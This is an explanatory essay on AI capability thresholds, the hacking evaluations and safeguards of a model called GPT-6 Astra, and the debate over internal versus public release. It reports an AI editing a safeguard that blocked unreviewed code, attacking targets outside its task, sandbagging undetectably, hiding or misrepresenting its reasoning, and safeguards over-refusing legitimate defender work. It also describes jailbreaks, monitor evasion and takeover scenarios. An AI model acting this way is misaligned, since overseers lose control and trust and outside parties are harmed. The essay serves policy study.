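OpenAI sets these levels in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if, with the right tools, it meets either of two conditions:

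- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

A hardened system is one with extra defences. Roughly, a High model lets attackers do much more of what they already do, while a Critical one might let a single person break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI.

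Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It must also secure the model during development. If the model is rated High for hacking ability, OpenAI must guard against misbehaviour by the model before using it internally on a large scale. A Critical model needs safeguards throughout its development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 it had not done so, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

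### How well Astra could hack

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The score may overstate its skill, because the flaws could have been in its training data. In one task described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

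OpenAI's security specialists also had Astra attack current software in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections, though the specialists then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the official version. Astra adapted its attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

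The security company Irregular tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and devices, compared with 34 for Sol. It solved none of the challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular still concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

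The published evidence falls a little short of the definition of Critical, which refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system, and the outside testers did not see that level of success. OpenAI gave Astra the higher rating anyway, as Anthropic had done when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule the danger out. This is some evidence that companies will not always interpret their thresholds in their own favour.

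Another test matters more for loss of control. OpenAI gave both models 22 programs with security flaws, based on the kinds of software it uses internally, including programs that control what can reach the internet. Astra broke into 10 of them and Sol into one. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these programs alone, because further barriers surround them. But an outer barrier provides less protection against a model that can often get through the inner one, and the models in July had already found a way past several barriers.

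### Refusing attackers and staying within the task

A model that can hack will not necessarily do so. OpenAI also compared how the two models respond to attackers and to limits on their work. The results are easy to misread because some tests left out the safeguards applied to customers' requests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused cyber requests written to trick it | 59% | 91.5% | The model's own training only |
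| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% | Cyber safeguards off |
| Tried to work around a warning | 64% | 19% | System-level safeguards off |
| Followed an attacker's hidden instructions at least once in 15 attempts | 27% | 8.5% | On, at least for Astra |

OpenAI measured the refusal rates on requests that other models wrote to get past its earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly and the rates don't describe ordinary traffic. OpenAI took half the requests from an attacking model it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise one attacker's style.

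Even a 91.5 percent refusal rate would be too low if refusal were the only defence. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds real-time classifiers, and it can restrict or ban accounts.

OpenAI tested this fuller system too. In its own searches, the company found new ways to get help with developing exploits, and it added protections against them. Four private companies, which could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, found no jailbreak broad and useful enough to count as serious. This is better than the result for GPT-5.5 a few months earlier, when AISI's testers found a single jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

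For the planted-target test, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, and placed an easier target nearby that was not part of the assignment. Sol attacked the easier target more than half the time, while Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3 percent of cases. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match this test, but warns that results from two planted targets provide little evidence about other situations.

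AISI found such a situation when it gave Astra hard security exercises in which previous attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. The network was simulated, so nobody was at risk. Astra attacked open-source projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts (12 percent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent) when they ruled out using it. Clear instructions therefore greatly reduced the attacks, but not every customer will write them. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. AISI was still investigating whether Astra attacked only because it suspected a simulation.

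*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by Gooding for the security company Socket, criticises OpenAI for leaving these findings out of its launch announcement, although the system card included them. Gooding also points out that a customer benefits from an agent's initiative, while a volunteer who maintains an unrelated project may have to work out that the agent's contribution is an attack.

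A simulation in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks through both models gave a better idea of everyday failures. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 seriously unauthorised actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. In one case, a safeguard stopped Astra from installing unreviewed code on a live system, so Astra changed the safeguard. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags, though OpenAI cautions that its employees' work differs from customers'. Even if a newly released model misbehaves half as often as an older one, the total number of incidents rises if people give it three times as much work.

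These results are also weaker evidence than they seem because Astra often recognises tests. The safety organisation Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long it was set to reason. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

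### A model that is harder to monitor

Astra's chain of thought, which OpenAI's monitors rely on, is less revealing than Sol's. Astra writes down less of its reasoning and has more control over what it writes. AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of competition mathematics problems of around 31 minutes' difficulty. The equivalent estimate for Sol was under 4 minutes. Astra's estimate may be inflated if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

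Monitors that can also see the model's actions do much better. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage its systems during an ordinary coding task. A monitor designed for that test caught nearly every attempt when it could see everything. OpenAI's regular monitoring was less reliable, and sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team immediately.

Deliberate underperformance on tests is harder to catch, because a wrong answer given on purpose looks like an honest mistake. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly without being noticed, the model usually succeeded. The company concluded that if Astra tried this on its own, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

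That is a problem for any policy based on capability thresholds, which only works if developers can find out what a model can do. OpenAI rated Astra below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, and those ratings could be too low if the model held back. OpenAI has not reported any sign that it did. Holding back wouldn't cast doubt on the Critical rating for hacking, because Astra cannot have faked a skill it lacks.

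### What the public got and what OpenAI held back

OpenAI had rejected both unrestricted release and limiting the strongest tools to a few chosen organisations in its cybersecurity action plan. Anthropic had at first taken the second approach, keeping Mythos Preview from the public to give defenders a head start. OpenAI instead released Astra to everyone and restricted some of what it would do.

Standard users can ask Astra to find and fix flaws in code. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses more advanced work, such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a flaw. OpenAI first gave those functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend many of them in stages to vetted defenders, through a trusted access programme called Daybreak Blue. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals must verify their identity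 and turn on stronger account security.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra with standard access completed 2.4 percent of a set of tasks that called for proof-of-concept exploits, and with Daybreak Blue it completed 92 percent. On simulated attacks of the kind companies commission to test their own defences, its completion rate rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. Trusted users still face limits. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of a separate set of unrestricted hacking requests.

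The restrictions therefore keep most of Astra's hacking ability from ordinary customers. They are still less secure than withholding the model, because the model every customer uses still has the full ability. Someone who finds a good jailbreak or steals a defender's account could use some of that ability. OpenAI's threat analysis covers both possibilities, along with people who split an attack into harmless-looking requests across several accounts.

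OpenAI added a monitor for customers' agents, similar to the one it uses internally. It reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause the work if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions. The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, so harm can happen before it intervenes. It also cannot pause some requests that reach OpenAI through other companies' software, because nothing links them into a single session.

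### Legitimate work that the safeguards block

Anthropic could block most dangerous biology requests without most customers noticing, but blocking dangerous hacking requests also blocks some of the work defenders do. A hospital's security team might need a proof-of-concept exploit to learn which of fifty reported flaws to fix first, or to persuade a manager to take a system offline for repairs. Standard Astra will help the team fix a flaw but won't demonstrate that the flaw is dangerous.

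Defenders had complained about this before Astra came out. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported on 10 August that many faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of Sol for vetted users.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards may also slow or stop other customers' legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. Someone using ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool may be able to review what happened and continue, but if a company's own software is calling the model, the task stops, perhaps when nobody is there to restart it.

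In an outside test of biology requests, the nonprofit SecureBio found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests they were supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2 percent for Sol's. They also refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests, compared with about 1 percent for Sol's. These rates come from a test set, so the effect on real researchers could be smaller or larger.

OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidise Daybreak for defenders with few resources, such as water utilities, community banks and open-source maintainers. Gooding reports that OpenAI intended these defenders to use the money within six months and would give priority to American organisations at first. The subsidy addresses one weakness of Anthropic's early programme, which mostly reached large companies. A small utility in another country would still have had to wait while attackers tried to get around the standard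 version's safeguards.

### Whether the threshold limited the release

The Critical threshold did change how OpenAI handled the model. Once the company thought, on 7 August, that Astra might have reached the threshold, it extended monitoring from training runs and tests to every internal use of Astra with tools. It paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules, encrypted the saved versions, and began requiring an alignment test before staff could use a new version. These measures applied to OpenAI's own researchers. The rules for High models had left them largely free to use a dangerous model on a small scale. OpenAI also developed the customers' monitor from this internal system.

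It's difficult to give the threshold all the credit, though, because the Hugging Face intrusion had happened only weeks before. Monitoring every internal use is the clearest effect of the threshold itself, since OpenAI says it added this requirement because of the finding on 7 August. A company with the same rules and no recent scandal might have done less or acted more slowly.

Some of the safeguards were also inadequate. OpenAI judged on 1 September that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, but the barriers around its research systems failed again on 20 September. Although a threshold can require a developer to build safeguards before release, someone still has to judge whether they work.

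OpenAI itself decides whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. The group relied on a safeguards report that OpenAI has published only in summary, partly to avoid helping attackers. "Sufficiently minimize" has no numerical threshold, so an outsider who read the whole report could disagree with the decision but could not show that it broke the rule.

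The best reason for suspicion is that OpenAI released the model just 27 days after being unable to rule out its highest danger level. The rule about halting development is especially awkward, because OpenAI paused only some of the work on Astra and continued the rest under tighter controls. In 2025 the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the company had yet to work out its response to Critical abilities. On 18 August OpenAI still planned to revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way.

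OpenAI could reply that the rating was provisional until September, or that its new security requirements were the missing standard. Both are reasonable readings of the text. But under the second reading, OpenAI wrote the standard after it had a model to judge by it, and found within weeks that the model passed. OpenAI may have been right about Astra, but a less careful company could follow the same procedure and reach the same result.

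Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments when it released an earlier coding model. OpenAI denied the accusation.

The decision to release Astra depended heavily on uncertain evidence. OpenAI acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor, but said it was confident in releasing it because it had behaved better than Sol in alignment tests. Yet Astra often detected that it was being tested, which makes it especially important to monitor real use. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit, which it has not disclosed, unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. Nearly all of its evidence comes from tests, many run with some safeguards off, rather than from how customers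 and criminals used Astra after 3 September.

Still, the threshold appears to have affected how and when OpenAI released Astra, though it had much less effect on whether the company released it. The release was designed to withhold the functions that made Astra Critical from ordinary customers, and everyone got the model later than OpenAI would otherwise have allowed. Later that month, OpenAI reportedly cancelled the release of another model over safety concerns, which suggests it is willing to block a release entirely.

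A threshold based only on capability also ignores how likely a model is to misbehave, so a model just below it can get lighter safeguards despite behaving worse in tests. On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra that it rated High, with the safeguards it had designed for GPT-5.6. In a test where a simulated message board urged each model to do something improper, such as disclosing private information, GPT-6 Sol complied 11 percent of the time and Astra never did. GPT-6 Sol also refused 79.8 percent of requests written to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 91.5 percent for Astra. The lighter safeguards may well be justified, since GPT-6 Sol is less capable.

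The framework has no level above Critical. A successor to Astra that could break into every fully hardened system Irregular tested would get the same rating, even though it would be far more dangerous. OpenAI would have to reassess whether its safeguards were sufficient, and it would have no higher threshold to indicate that they were out of date.

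## The argument against delaying public release alone

Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it, and OpenAI's staff used Astra before customers could. The internal-public gap is the difference in ability between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use. Delaying a release widens this gap if work inside the company continues. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a note that the AI Futures Project published around the end of June 2026, argues that such delays may do more harm than good. Its author wrote it quickly, gives only a personal view and calls the recommendation tentative.

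### How the danger could arise before release

The note deals mainly with two dangers: a misaligned AI taking over, and a small group using an obedient one to seize power. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A developer uses its best model for AI research before the public can use it.
2. The model helps to build a stronger successor. Once a model does all of the research, its goals largely determine the successor's goals.
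3. It will be very hard to keep a successor that is able to take over from reaching the public, so a check just before release comes too late.
4. Delaying the release does nothing about this if internal work continues.
5. Delay also has costs. Society gets less warning, power stays with a few people, and outsiders cannot use the model for safety research or to help institutions reason and cooperate.

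The author concludes that companies and governments shouldn't delay public deployment unless they also "slow down AI development and internal deployment". Anyone who thinks a model is too dangerous to sell can still delay it if they also slow the work inside the company, so this is not a general case for fast release. The AI Futures Project wants that kind of slowdown. In July it called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

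The author illustrates the argument with "AI 2027", the group's 2025 scenario. In it, a model called Agent-4 takes over all of a company's AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. A descendant of Agent-5 kills off humanity in 2030, long after people have lost the chance to stop it. The public, whose models are months behind, sees too little to react.

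The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which has less evidence behind it than the first. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) warns that a misaligned internal model could pass subtle biases to its successors, and cites an experiment in which as few as 100 poisoned training examples changed a model's behaviour. The experiment shows that a small amount of bad data can matter, but not that a model can pass its own goals to the next one while people are choosing the data and testing the result. The premise becomes much more plausible if people stop doing those things, which is the situation the author has in mind.

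The author gives four reasons for the third premise. A model able to take over might pretend to be safe, or might outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. Such a model would be so useful that rival companies or countries would press ahead. It might also escape or be stolen. The author accepts that a company could in theory hold such a model back, because taking over is harder from inside a company than after a public release. Companies can evidently still refuse to release today's models, as OpenAI reportedly did in September. But OpenAI also conceded that it would probably not catch Astra deliberately underperforming on tests, so the worry that a model might pretend to be safe isn't far-fetched.

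Internal use can also help a developer learn how well its model behaves. OpenAI found through internal use that its long-running model ignored limits. The author gives this benefit some weight but would rather developers learned about such behavior in settings with lower stakes than AI research.

### How wide the gap has been

In *If it's not safe for the public*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Brinton used a chart published by METR to estimate how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones. From late February to late September, the company's best internal model scored on average about 5 points higher than its best public one on AECI, Anthropic's version of a general index of AI ability. The chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, so any smaller team that had a model earlier was further ahead of the public.

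A gap of a few index points can be a big advantage for the company that has it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex. Two days after Astra's release, Sottiaux wrote that it had probably been OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage before it was generally available, and that it had moved some of his team's plans forward by six months. He was promoting a product that had just gone on sale, so his figure may be too high.

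Public release closes only part of the gap between AI companies and outsiders. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who thinks that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. The figure is loose, but if it is anywhere near right, an outsider with the same model would still get much less out of it.

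### Faster research inside Anthropic

The best evidence for the first premise is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its researchers, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

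Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on AECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

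Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, worked out what this implies for the people doing the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

- A model's ability depends on computing power and on better methods. Computing power did not speed up, so methods must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast as before.
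- Better methods need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, the work must speed up by the square of that amount, or four to nine times.
- Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace takes still more, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold. This is close to Cotra's estimate, though she calls hers very uncertain and people are poor judges of their own productivity. If the figure is even roughly right, a company that withholds a model from the public keeps a very large advantage for itself.

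The assessment also supports the claim that a gap leaves society uninformed. Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at public models could have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that nothing else had changed. The acceleration became clear once METR included the unreleased models. Even then, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Some of the facts that would help society prepare would also help rivals catch up.

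But the note's argument is about AI that does all the research, and Anthropic has not reached that point. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says much the same. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. Choosing what to study takes the same kind of judgment as designing tests, which is harder to train because nobody can check the answer automatically.

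That protection may not last long. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's response to METR, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects AI-driven progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic said in a securities filing of 10 November that it had met this threshold based on the pace it expected. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought models from as early as July might plausibly have crossed an earlier warning level, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

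### Why the same delay costs more as research speeds up

*Model access for third-parties*, a post from about the same time as the note, predicted that public models would lag the best internal ones by three to six months. It argued that a lag of fixed length would increasingly hurt safety researchers, auditors and others outside the leading companies.

Let U(T) be the research speed-up from the best internal model at time T. Outsiders whose model is d months older get only U(T − d), so

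insiders' advantage = U(T) ÷ U(T − d)

If the speed-up doubles every six months, a three-month lag in public release keeps insiders' speed-up at about 1.4 times the public's for as long as that rate holds. If progress accelerates until the speed-up doubles every month, the same lag makes insiders' speed-up 8 times the public's.

The post's figures are forecasts for software research, taken from the AI Futures Project's model. The post marks the two lagged figures for June 2028 as guesses. The table below adds the resulting advantage.

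| Forecast date and type of AI | Insiders' speed-up | Outsiders 3 months behind | Outsiders 6 months behind | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028, automates coding | 2.8 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| February 2029, beats top experts at nearly everything | 84 | 9 | 3.3 | 9 to 25 |
| May 2029, superintelligence | 1,700 | 84 | 9 | 20 to 190 |

At the February 2029 rates, insiders would do 21 years' worth of ordinary software research in three months, while outsiders three months behind would do a little over two. An auditor in that position would have great trouble checking the insiders' work before the insiders moved on.

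The author expects the table to overstate the gap, because outsiders mostly work on problems where AI helps less than it does with software. The dates, however, now look late by the forecasters' own estimates. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts would arrive before 2028. The argument depends on progress continuing to accelerate, not on the dates or the exact multipliers. METR found that progress had sped up once, which is limited evidence that it will keep accelerating.

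### Misuse in the near, medium and long term

The note on delay concedes that release can increase misuse. It argues that delay helps against misuse in the near term (weeks to months), has an unclear effect in the medium term, and is probably, though not conclusively, bad in the long term.

The near-term concession makes sense because attackers can't use a model they don't have. The author still thought the catastrophic risk from models like Mythos was quite low and would have released Mythos Preview soon after training. That judgment seems to understate the biological risk, given Anthropic's warning that month about what Mythos 5 could do without safeguards.

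Biology is also where a company has the best alternative to delay. The author thinks that attackers have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity, but that refusals do less harm to defenders, so a filter like the one on Fable 5 can replace a delay. In cybersecurity, a filter hinders defenders, so a short delay with early access for them makes more sense, provided they fix flaws quickly enough to benefit from it.

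The author argues that over the medium term, roughly one to five years, wide release teaches developers about risks and lets more people defend themselves. This argument fits cybersecurity well, since businesses patched their software quickly with a Claude model that was already public. It fits biology poorly, because few people could use a better model for defence and even one serious failure would be too many.

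The long-term argument is that the worst weapons may come from technology that superintelligent AI invents. If so, today's filters and patches will matter much less than how well society handled the arrival of such AI. The argument applies equally to biology and hacking, and nothing that has happened so far can test it. It also assumes that public release helps society handle that arrival, which is what the rest of the note sets out to show, so it adds little for a reader who doubted the main argument.

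The author also considers the opposite policy of permanently keeping public models well behind so that defenders always have better ones. That would take great discipline and a lot of money, and a later jump in public models would catch society unprepared. Rivals would also have to cooperate. Downloadable models are only months behind at hacking, so a company that held back for a year would lose customers without keeping the ability from attackers.

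### Copying, revenue and the first step towards slowing down

The author thinks the biggest downside of release may be that it speeds up AI research elsewhere. Rivals can use the released model in their own research or distill it, which means training their own model on its answers. Both bring dangerous abilities forward and shorten the leader's lead. If having Astra moved some of OpenAI's plans forward by six months, it could presumably do something similar for a rival that buys access.

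The author guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this, but gives no calculation. The two are hard to compare because a shorter lead is bad if the leading company would have used the time to be careful, but good if it would have used it to gather power. People who trust the leading company more than its rivals will therefore weigh the note's argument differently from people who trust none of them.

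Developers can try to release a model without helping rivals' research by blocking requests about frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do with Fable. In the discussion under "Model access for third-parties", several researchers said that Fable's safeguards had stopped harmless work, including experiments on toy models, though another had done similar work without trouble. A METR researcher wrote that always having to work under those safeguards would be "pretty bad for our ability to measure AI R&D". Blocking these requests therefore also keeps outsiders from checking the model. It is probably less effective against distillation, since a rival can learn a lot from answers to ordinary coding questions.

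Revenue links release to risk more directly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026. That is about $1.25 billion a week, more than the cost of a leading training run a year earlier, which AI Frontiers had put at close to $1 billion. Most of the money goes on running the service and other costs, and newer training runs cost more, but sales on this scale help to pay for stronger models. They also pay for AI research done by AI. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of their own, and the median researcher's use would have cost a customer over $600 a day.

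The note says little about revenue, which is a weakness, because delay would slow internal development after all if withholding a model cut off the money for its successor. The size of this effect is uncertain. When a reader of the post on access asked how companies could keep growing without releasing better models, its author replied that they could sell existing models to more customers, show new ones privately to investors, take government money or use their models to run businesses of their own. A two-month delay would hardly affect a company with $65 billion in sales, but a two-year delay probably would, particularly since Cloutier and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could already do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its business.

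Delaying release might also be a first step towards slowing everything else. The author thinks this is very possible and asks only that people who delay for this reason admit it. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public while its own staff used it widely, but OpenAI tightened its internal use of Astra before releasing it. OpenAI's rules covered development as well as release, though the Hugging Face intrusion may have had as much to do with the tightening. A delay is more likely to lead to limits on internal use when the rule behind it covers internal use from the start.

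### The November 2026 debate over internal-only models

By November, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether to stop releasing their strongest models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. The sources said that both companies had models far stronger than their public ones, and that these had proved difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

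The employees had two main technical worries. As models become more capable, they get better at cheating to earn rewards in training, including by getting round their safeguards. The most advanced models also show less of their reasoning. Sources said some models had hidden it entirely or written a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Some insiders also feared that executives would put profit first.

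OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

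Mills's sources are anonymous, and two dozen people can't show how common these fears are among thousands of employees. But Anthropic accepts the note's central point in its reply, and the fears are a poor argument for keeping models internal. A model that its developer can't contain in a test is dangerous wherever it runs, and inside the company it may have access to the computers that train its successor. The note's author had suggested in June that a model too dangerous for either internal or public use might be too dangerous to train. Employees who want to stop training are closer to that position than those who want to stop selling.

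In one option Mills describes, companies would keep their strongest models internal and sell narrower products built on them, for example for science or mathematics. This would bring in revenue and make copying harder. It would also be close to what the note warns against, because the public would see what the products did without learning what the underlying model could do.

### Waiting before a model builds its successor

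Several people proposed limiting companies' internal use of models instead. Brinton would let a company use only publicly released models for its internal research. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Patel (2026) describes a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a new model to help develop a stronger one. Patel would also require the model to be on public sale for at least 90 days before it can help build its successor. The note had suggested something similar in June for models close to automating AI research.

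Amodei's version would slow research but could leave the public waiting. Patel's version would also give outsiders time with a model before insiders use it to develop the next one. His rule would slow progress most when progress was fastest, since insiders would always be working with a model at least three months old. In the forecast for February 2029, the speed-up would be about 9 instead of 84. This estimate is rough because the forecast assumes no such rule had slowed earlier research.

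These rules would work badly if they pushed companies to release models too soon. In May, Anthropic thought no company had strong enough safeguards to sell a model like Mythos Preview to the public. Under Patel's rule, Anthropic would have had to either stop using the model to build its successor or release it anyway, and a company in a close race might choose to release it. The rules also need to define "the same model". If a company sells a heavily filtered version and uses the unfiltered one for research, it could comply while keeping much of the gap between what it can use and what the public can use.

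### Access for selected outsiders

A company that isn't ready to release its best models publicly could still let outside researchers use them. "Model access for third-parties" argues for giving access to auditors, academic laboratories and groups working on alignment or defences, and suggests they could put billions of dollars' worth of AI labour into safety. Some of them need a model to speed up their research, and others need to study the model itself, which may require retraining it or looking at its internal workings.

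Giving a limited number of outsiders access should carry much less risk of misuse and copying than public release. One reader of the post argued that a company could do this without adding much risk if it gave access to only one outsider for every five employees who had it. Outsiders may also do most of the safety work, since they include the researchers at every company except the leading one.

The note on delay doubts that limited access is enough, and guesses that it misses most of the benefits of public release. Limited access does little for public awareness, because a few hundred researchers under confidentiality agreements can't show a country what AI can do. It also leaves the company deciding who gets access. METR's work at Anthropic shows the value and limits of this arrangement. Without access, nobody outside would have known how much research had sped up. But Anthropic controlled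 what METR could publish. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions might affect its future access to companies.

Access has been uneven. Security teams can apply to both companies for models with fewer restrictions, but researchers discussing the post knew of no similar scheme for AI research. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for testing, while Apollo Research had no exemption from Fable's limits on AI research at the time. Groups also can't easily prepare to qualify. The post's author had expected good security to be the main requirement, but Anthropic chose its first Mythos partners for the software they maintained, and nationality soon seemed to matter more.

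## Laws and orders that act on capability or on release

Amodei and Patel want the law to limit how companies use new models internally. The rules governments had adopted by late 2026 mostly depend on a model's size or whether its developer is releasing it. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, its stated concern was which foreigners could use them.

### Washington's actions in June 2026

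On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It required the director of the National Security Agency to decide, from classified tests, which AI models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence.

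The order also told officials to help defenders prepare by setting up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and by helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. Anthropic's Glasswing programme had mostly missed such organisations at first. But only hacking ability counts towards the threshold, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the framework unless it was also good at hacking. The order does not limit a developer's own use of its models.

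Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a much stricter measure on Anthropic. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied equally to Canadians and Russians, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

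The letter cited an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the letter or its reasons at the time. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said officials had told it, only verbally, about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

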